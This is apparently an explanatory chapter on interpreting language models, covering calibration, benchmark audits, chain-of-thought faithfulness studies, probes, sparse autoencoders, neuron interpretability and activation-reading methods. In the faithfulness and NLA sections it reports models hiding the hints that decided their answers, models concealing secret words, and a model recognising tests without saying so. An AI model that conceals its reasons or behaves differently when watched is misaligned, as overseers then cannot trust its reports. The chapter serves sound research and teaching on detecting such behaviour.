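Software that always takes the most probable token will write "good" every time, at any temperature. Software that samples draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it will write "salty" in about 24 of 100 runs at temperature 1 and in about 12 at temperature 0.5. The model computes the same scores in every run. But the chosen word becomes part of the input for the next step, so a text that continues from "salty" may turn into a complaint to the waiter. Over ten such choices, sampling at temperature 1 would pick the most probable word all ten times in less than 2 percent of runs.

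Taking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose "good" has a probability of 0.67 and "salty" has a probability of 0.24. If the likeliest word after "good" has a probability of 0.3, that pair has a probability of 0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20. If "salty" has a continuation with a probability of 0.95, that pair has a probability of 0.24 × 0.95 ≈ 0.23. The software would never find the second pair because it would already have chosen "good".

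The readout can also change how accurate a model appears to be. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Each oracle had to name a secret word that the other model had learned but never wrote. When the researchers scored each of the 20 possible words directly, instead of letting the oracle write freely, accuracy rose for all four oracles and more than doubled in the best case. They attribute the gain to generic words such as "secret", which take probability away from the right answer in free text. But the list of candidates is a large hint, and someone investigating an unfamiliar model may not have such a list.

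### When a probability can be believed

Softmax always produces positive numbers that add up to 1, but this does not make them good estimates of how likely each answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a probability of 80 percent are correct 80 percent of the time. In the soup example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the top word's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. If these words were answers to a quiz, the top answer would be the same at both temperatures and would be right equally often, so at most one of the two settings could be well calibrated.

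Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group answers by probability, for example 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. In each group they take the difference between the average probability and the share of answers that were right. They then average these differences, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 90 percent to 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60 percent to another 50, of which 30 are right. The first group is off by 0.2 and the second by 0, so the error is 0.1.

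*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured this for six open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It compared each pretrained model with a version further trained by its developers to follow instructions and hold conversations. The average error in the models' probabilities was about 0.06 for the pretrained models and 0.22 for the conversational ones in their usual chat format, even though accuracy rose from about 68 to 73 percent. Most of the increase in error came from the further training, and a small part came from the chat format. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that one cause is that reward models tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

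The researchers also showed each conversational model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the estimate. These models are fairly small, and the size of the effect may differ in the largest commercial ones.

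A model's stated confidence can be an even worse guide than its probabilities. Torrielli and colleagues had their four oracles state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and the number gave no useful signal for any of them. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often each answer came back worked much better. In one example, an oracle stated 100 percent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while counting gave 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

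Even good calibration would not show which answers are right. A model that gives 70 percent to every answer, and is right 70 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help anyone decide which of those answers to trust.

### From a derivation to a success rate

A physician who doubted one of MYCIN's recommendations could trace it back through numbered rules to the facts about the patient. NETtalk had no such rules to explain its pronunciations. To judge whether it had memorised its training words or captured regularities of English, Sejnowski and Rosenberg relied on its 78 percent accuracy on the child's next 439 words. Most claims about trained networks now rest on this kind of evidence. Developers keep some examples out of training, test the finished network on them and report how often it is right.

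Rule-based programs needed success rates too. MYCIN's derivations showed that its advice followed from its rules, but it took a blind comparison with specialists to show that the advice was good. With a network, a sceptic usually has only the success rate, and no derivation to check for the case at hand.

A network's accuracy on held-out cases is good evidence that it has not merely memorised its training examples. It also estimates how often the network will be right on further cases of the same kind. NETtalk's 78 percent is a reasonable forecast for more speech by the same child, but a poor one for a page of medical terms. A listener cannot use it to tell whether a particular word is one of the mistakes. Nor can a reader infer the network's method from its accuracy, since the horse classifier from the previous section passed its tests with the help of a source tag.

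All of this assumes the test is sound. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of how well language models write software. Each problem comes from a fault that someone reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the faulty code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts screened 1,699 candidate problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

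OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 problems, which is 59.4 percent of those audited and 16 percent of the whole set. In one case the tests required a function name that the problem description did not mention, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

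The audit also found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the problems. Given a short extract from one description, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmers' fix. It also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

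Overly strict tests lower the score by rejecting good solutions, while memorised fixes raise it by passing. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. With 500 problems, the margin of error due to chance is about three and a half percentage points either way, but this margin does not account for tests that measure the wrong thing.

OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that collection too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the collection's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks equal to at least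 a tenth of the set.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them, and it relied partly on its own models to find the faults. But five engineers also reviewed each task the automatic filter flagged, and they judged more tasks to be broken than the models did. The second audit is especially informative because SWE-Bench Pro was meant to fix its predecessor's problems.

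### Whether written reasoning restores the derivation

In the case of the unmentioned parameter, the model's written reasoning revealed something that the score did not show. Reasoning models write this text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It often reads like a derivation, with premises, intermediate steps and a conclusion, so a reader could easily take it for the network's equivalent of a MYCIN trace.

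MYCIN's interpreter recorded each rule as it applied it, whereas a chain of thought is more output from the same network, chosen token by token through softmax like the rest of the answer. Each token becomes part of the model's later input and can change what follows. But this procedure does not ensure that the text includes everything that influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer.

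As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The basic method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions. When models were trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent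 of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed it to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own reply in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7 percent of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Models acknowledged the answer-key hint 79.4 percent of the time, but the hint about their own supposed earlier reply only 35.5 percent of the time.

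Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent in Young's experiment, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. This does not show that the model became more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints, different criteria for counting a mention, and possibly a different version of the model. The criteria can change the rate substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classification methods to the same data and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another. Some methods look for any mention of the hint,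 while others check whether the reasoning depends on it. The faithfulness rate therefore depends partly on how it is measured, and comparing rates from studies that used different methods is unsafe.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. They argue that a summary of a complicated computation has to leave things out, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. In three small models, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, which means that the reasoning had affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

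They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. With hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra samples made little difference. If each sample independently had just a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would be enough to reach the 90 percent figure, so someone who read only one chain of thought could still miss the hint most of the time.

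Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving a hint out of written reasoning does not prove the rest of it false, but for someone who wants a derivation, omitting the decisive premise is a serious defect. If a physician asked MYCIN why it had identified an organism and the trace omitted the decisive laboratory result, the trace would have failed at its main purpose. Written reasoning is more useful as a source of clues than as a derivation. An investigator has something to follow up if the reasoning includes a stolen answer key or a memory of a later version of the software, but learns little if it includes nothing suspicious.

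### Checking a proof

Some results can be checked without a faithful account of how the model produced them. If a model outputs 83 × 97 as a factorization of 8,051, anyone can check it by multiplying the two numbers, whether the model calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed. Similarly, a mathematician can check each step of a mathematical proof, and so can a proof-checking program if the proof is in a formal language.

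Lyu and colleagues applied a similar idea to other kinds of reasoning. In their method, which Young describes in *Lie to Me*, a language model translates a question into a program, and an ordinary interpreter runs it to get the answer. The program is a true derivation of the answer, much as MYCIN's rules were. However, the model still has to translate the question correctly. If it turns "at least three" into "more than three", the interpreter will correctly run the wrong program. The method also does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can express as a program.

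MYCIN's trace accurately recorded how the program had reached its advice, but it didn't show whether the advice was right. With a valid proof from a model, a reader can be sure the theorem is true without learning how the model found the proof. The reader still needs the model's success rate to estimate how likely it is to prove the next theorem.

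## Reading hidden activity: neurons, directions and descriptions in words

To learn how a model found a proof, an investigator has to look at the activations between input and output. These are easy to record, but it is hard to decide which part of them to read. A meaning might belong to a single unit, to a particular combination of units or to the pattern over a whole layer, or it might take a sentence to express.

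### Comparing whole patterns

In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. The family-tree network, for example, encoded 24 people with six units. A local representation instead gives each item its own unit. Six on-off units can represent only six items locally, but they have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Patterns can also overlap, so what a network learns about one item carries over to similar ones. But a reader can't find an item in a distributed representation by looking for a single unit.

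Sejnowski and Rosenberg met this problem in NETtalk, their network for pronouncing English. About a fifth of its 80 hidden units were strongly active for a typical input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. They therefore compared whole patterns:

1. They ran the trained network on its training words and recorded the activations of all 80 hidden units for every letter.
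2. They sorted these records by letter and sound, so that "c" pronounced as in "cat" was in a different group from "c" pronounced as in "city". There were 79 groups.
3. They averaged the records in each group, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers.
4. They arranged the 79 lists in a tree by hierarchical cluster analysis, which puts lists on neighbouring branches if the straight-line distance between them is small.

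With two units instead of 80, the patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) are 0.14 apart, while (0.1, 0.9) is about 1 away from both. The tree would join the close pair, then add the third pattern.

NETtalk's tree completely separated vowels from consonants, then grouped vowels mainly by letter and consonants by similarity of sound. The separation is not very surprising, because the codes the network had to produce already described vowels and consonants partly by different properties. A more informative result came when Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the similarities between patterns, and therefore the trees, were nearly the same.

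In *Finding Structure in Time*, Jeffrey Elman (1990) used cluster analysis on a network trained to predict each next word in a stream of simple sentences, such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so the encoding carried no information about grammar or meaning. At every step, the 150 hidden units received the current word and a copy of their own activations from the previous step, which gave the network a memory of the context.

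Elman trained the network on 10,000 sentences, about 27,000 words. He recorded the hidden pattern for every occurrence of every word, averaged the patterns for each word and clustered the 29 averages. Nouns and verbs formed the two main branches. Within these, verbs were grouped by whether they took an object and nouns by whether they were animate, with smaller groups for humans, animals, food and breakable things. When Elman replaced "man" with the new word "zog" and ran the network without further training, "zog" took the place of "man" among the other words.

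Elman's program had generated the sentences from word classes much like these, so the network recovered a structure that was already in the data, although its input didn't label any word as a noun. Elman also added the labels on the branches. A cluster tree shows which items produce similar patterns, but a person has to work out what those items have in common.

### Probes and directions

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a network's activations. The commonest kind is the linear probe:

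p = σ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + b).

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations of a layer, v₁ to vₙ and b are numbers that the researcher trains, σ is the sigmoid, and p is the estimated probability that the input has the property. To build a probe for plural nouns, for example, the researcher collects labelled sentences, runs the network on them, records the activations and trains the probe on those activations, keeping the network's own weights fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

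A linear probe is a single formal neuron that takes another network's hidden activity as input, and it is usually trained with an error-correction rule. It can find information that no individual unit shows. In this invented example, two units respond to four nouns.

| Noun | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2 minus unit 1 | Probe's estimate for "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (singular) | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
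| river (singular) | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| cats (plural) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| rivers (plural) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.92 |

No threshold on either unit alone separates singular from plural, but a threshold on the difference between their activations does. The probe in the table has weights of −10 and 10 and a bias of −0.5. Each activation pattern can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The list of weights v is then a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far a point lies along it, which is what researchers mean when they describe a feature as a direction.

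A probe can only find properties for which someone has labelled examples. It can also succeed on information that the network never uses, so checking for use requires a different kind of test. Some features are also curved rather than straight. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks*, an article from an interpretability company, reports that the days of the week and the months of the year form loops in the activations of language models, and that years in history lie along smooth curves. A linear probe for Monday could still work, because a straight cut can separate one point on a circle from the rest. But seven probes, one for each day, would not reveal the circle unless someone compared them.

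### Three features in two dimensions

If features are directions, a network can store more features than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by using directions that overlap.

Two units can hold three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. For example, A can have the direction (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87). An active feature adds its direction to the units' activations. To read a feature, one multiplies each unit's activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction and adds the results.

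| Active features | Activations of the two units | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | After setting negative readings to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it reads 1 and the two absent features read −0.5. A cut-off at zero removes this interference. When A and B are active together, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both appear half as strong as they are. When all three are active, they cancel out and the units show no activity.

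The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each is active for 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Then at least one is active for about 3 percent of inputs, and a second one interferes in only about 1 percent of those cases. The network makes a few errors but can represent 50 percent more features than it has units. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks trained on rare features do arrange them this way.

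Readings become less clean as more features share the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts, and "dog" and "heart" active together might look like "apple". With five evenly spaced directions, an active feature produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbours, so a cut-off at zero no longer removes these false readings. Layers with thousands of units can represent many more features with little interference, because they have a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

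Superposition would also explain why single units can be hard to read. In the table's example, the first unit's activation depends on A, B and C. Someone who didn't know the three directions and recorded only the inputs that activated the unit would find a mixture. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find overlapping feature directions without labelled examples. It takes the activations h from one place in the model, converts them into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

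f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d,

where ReLU is the cut-off that sets negative numbers to 0. Each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|).

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second term penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active for any input. The researcher chooses the second term's weight, λ.

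The three features in two dimensions show why the penalty is necessary. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the activations (1, 0) exactly. So do strengths of 2, 1 and 1, because the three directions add up to zero and an extra unit of each changes nothing. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 for the description that uses only A and 0.4 for the one that uses all three features. The penalty also makes this kind of SAE systematically underestimate the strength of features. A strength of 0.95 for A gives a total loss of 0.0975, slightly less than the 0.1 for the correct value of 1. Later versions reduce this problem, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising strength.

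An SAE produces directions without labels. To interpret one, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most and guesses what they have in common.

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used SAEs to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The following year, the company extracted millions of features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to an image-recognition network that Google had introduced in 2014. The SAEs divided some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and revealed detectors for curves at angles that no known neuron covered.

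SAE reconstructions were less impressive. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This estimate was extrapolated from known trends, but it means that the SAE's features left out a good deal that the model needed.

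Researchers have continued to build SAEs for newer models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, lists SAEs for the open model families Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Researchers now check more carefully how much of a model's activity the readable features account for. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on activations from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, as it completed sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. The correct continuation is the recipient's name, and Munigety found features that responded strongly to particular names. The whole SAE explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the activations, perhaps partly because all the sentences followed similar templates, but the 15 name features explained only 31 percent.

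Other researchers questioned whether the second network was necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, so explaining the model's behaviour with neurons need not involve more parts than explaining it with SAE features.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers had interpreted single neurons before they turned to SAEs. An article on *curve detectors* in the online journal Distill examined neurons in InceptionV1, the same image network. These neurons respond to curves at particular angles, and the article concluded that they had no meaningful secondary function. A neuron deeper in the network, however, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in 2020, and it became a standard example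 of polysemanticity. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons.

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread this evidence. He had looked at the cat-and-car images hundreds of times. Then, according to a passage from the essay quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he spent a few seconds asking what one thing the neuron might be detecting and saw that it was a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell; round shapes inhibit it.

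According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

He proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. In this account, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect other, related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The meanings of a neuron are therefore connected, even if the connection is hard to see. Under superposition, a network puts unrelated features in the same neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, so one of the neuron's meanings is almost no help in predicting the others.

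Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements meant to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, compared with almost none originally, even though the model's size and training data were the same. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones. This is better evidence against superposition in that network than a new interpretation of one neuron, because a shortage of neurons should have produced more combinations of unrelated categories.

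### Counting the jobs of a neuron

The essay's best-known figure is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in this kind of model compute

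a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The list x is the residual stream, a set of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The weights g form a gate that controls whether the neuron responds much at all, and the weights u determine the strength and sign of its response. If g·x is 2, the gate contributes about 1.76, so the activation a is about 5.3 when u·x is 3 and about −5.3 when u·x is −3. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of weights, so its positive and negative poles shift what later layers read in opposite directions. Counting the poles separately makes it easier for each to have a single function.

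Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. He also says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one treats as a single thing. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He added a single score partly because early readers felt lost without one, but warns against relying on it too much.

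As thezvi points out, the 90 percent is not comparable to the roughly 1.7 percent that many news reports set beside it. The lower figure is the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons that a 2023 OpenAI project, led by Cammarata, could interpret. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons and found that about 70 percent had one main meaning, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Since the model was the same, the increase from 1.7 percent must come from better tools and different criteria for what counts as interpretable. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

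Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criteria are too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the criteria matter. Cammarata can call it one neuron with offshoots because its meanings have a common history. But someone who wants to know what the neuron indicates in a particular text still has to choose between a pair of letters and a phrase about home improvement.

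*NeuronScope* (2026) shows that the number of jobs a neuron appears to have depends on how narrowly each job is defined. Its method uses language models to break down the texts that activate a neuron into simple conditions, then groups similar conditions. For neurons in the fifth layer of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the method produced an average of about five groups per neuron. One group might cover statements about causes, and another the use of prepositions. A reader who defines jobs more broadly could count several of these groups as one.

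Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear main job. He worries that explaining some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. In Hindustan Times' version of the argument, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The meaning would then lie in the combination, which is why researchers turned from neurons to directions.

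Looking for one thing that unites a neuron's responses can also mislead. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, which seem unrelated but are all made or grown in Italy. But Italy produces so many things that a determined reader could find an Italian connection for almost any list. A unifying description is convincing only if it predicts responses that its writer had not looked at.

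### Evidence after the essay

Goodfire published such a test on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata among them, studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and described each one in ordinary language. Another language model then received only the description:

- It judged whether the neuron would fire somewhere in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
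- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers removed the neuron and put these estimates in its place, they recovered 73 percent of the lost performance that such a replacement could restore. This result covers strong activations only.
- It wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The comparison with random text is a lenient test, because a description such as "places in the western United States" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. A vague description makes the token-by-token estimates harder to get right.

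Tigges and colleagues also examined which parts of the network drive a neuron and which use its output. They use the word "mode" for a group of cases in which a neuron plays the same role. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Their conclusion is more modest than the essay's title. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions, not always one.

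The researchers also measured sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 percent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, tested whether this holds for other models. It reported how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons for every token, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons needed per token was still about twenty times as high in the largest model, because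 it has so many more neurons. These results are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job, but they mean that explaining a single prediction may involve many more neurons in a larger model, and that 7.8 percent is not typical of models in general.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic examine what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Someone who read only the activating texts would see two topics, hacking and the Bible, and could miss that the neuron adds the same name in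 both.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes it easier to tell what a neuron is doing at a particular moment, but the same neuron may still play different roles on different occasions. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A direction trained for the purpose therefore still tends to be the better detector, but using a neuron doesn't require collecting labels.

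### Asking a model about an activation

Methods based on probes, SAEs or individual neurons describe activity using a fixed list of items. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that these methods cannot express a concept missing from the list. A sentence can combine familiar words to describe something nobody anticipated.

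Activation oracles, the language models that had to name secret words in Torrielli and colleagues' tests, produce sentences by answering questions. Their training works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers run the model under study, the target model, on a text and record its activations at one or more tokens.
2. They insert these activations into the oracle at the place of marker tokens in its prompt, next to a question such as what the text is about.
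3. The oracle writes an answer without seeing the text.
4. The researchers compare this with the known answer, which they can take from the text, and adjust the oracle's weights by ordinary fine-tuning.

After training on many such questions, an oracle can also answer new ones, but what it can reliably report depends on the questions and answers it learned from. Nobody has an answer key for what a model represents beyond what is in the text, although that is often what investigators most want to know.

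### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026. It resembles an SAE, but with a written description in place of the list of feature strengths. Two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model, learn together:

1. The researchers run the target model on a text and record its activations h at one token and one layer.
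2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a marker token in a fixed prompt and writes a description in words.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a list of numbers ĥ, its estimate of h.
4. The closer ĥ is to h, the higher the reward for the description. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with high rewards, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately.

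In the version that Blasi Núñez and colleagues describe, the reward ignores the overall size of the activations and depends only on their direction:

reward = −2 × (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between h and ĥ. A perfect reconstruction earns 0, one at a right angle earns −2, and one in the opposite direction earns −4. At an angle of 37 degrees, the cosine is about 0.8 and the reward about −0.4.

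The reward does not require the description to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people cannot understand. Munigety recounts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found the descriptions readable and informative in tests on three of Anthropic's models. One likely reason is that both copies could already read and write English when training began, so ordinary language was the easiest code to use.

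The fraction of variance explained measures how much information is preserved when an activation is described in words and then reconstructed from that description. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Large models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a fifth to two fifths of the variation was lost. The descriptions also include false statements about the text that the target model was reading, and further training does not make these less frequent.

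Even so, NLAs have revealed things that a model did not write. In audits of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic used them to find signs that the model recognised it was being tested when it had not said so, even in its chain of thought.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reflect the structure of the activations or just contain related words. They used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They subtracted the activations for "man" from those for "king", added those for "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizer, which had learned only from single activations. In tests with 30,176 such combinations and four models, the description included the expected word (here "queen") 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. The activations for "woman" alone might have produced "queen", so the researchers also looked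 at only the analogies where the added word never produced the answer by itself. The rate was still 77 to 82 percent.

Subtraction may work between two models as well as within one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, recorded their activations and subtracted the original model's activations for the same input. The difference is the change that fine-tuning made to the activations. For most of the fine-tuned models, the verbalizer's description of this difference contained the secret word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the method did not need the fine-tuned model to write anything. On models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow tasks, NLAs identified the problem better than a method without access to activations, but not as well as the best existing techniques for comparing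 two models.

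## Testing a reading by changing the network

If a verbalizer can name the secret word that a model conceals, the model's activations almost certainly carry information about that word. But the model may not use that information, because much of what a network carries does not affect its output. To find out what does, researchers change the network's activations or weights and see what happens to the output.

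### Information that a network ignores

Suppose a fire alarm has two hidden units. The first comes on when there is both smoke and heat, and the second comes on when it is dark outside. The output unit has a threshold of 1, and its weights are 1 for the first hidden unit and 0 for the second. A probe for "night" could be right every time by reading the second unit, but the alarm would behave the same if someone removed that unit.

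A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to play a word game in which each copy hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even while the model was answering an unrelated request. But the probes' training and test examples came from the same copies, so, as Bersia and Gaintseva point out, the probes may have detected a trace of the particular copy rather than the word itself.

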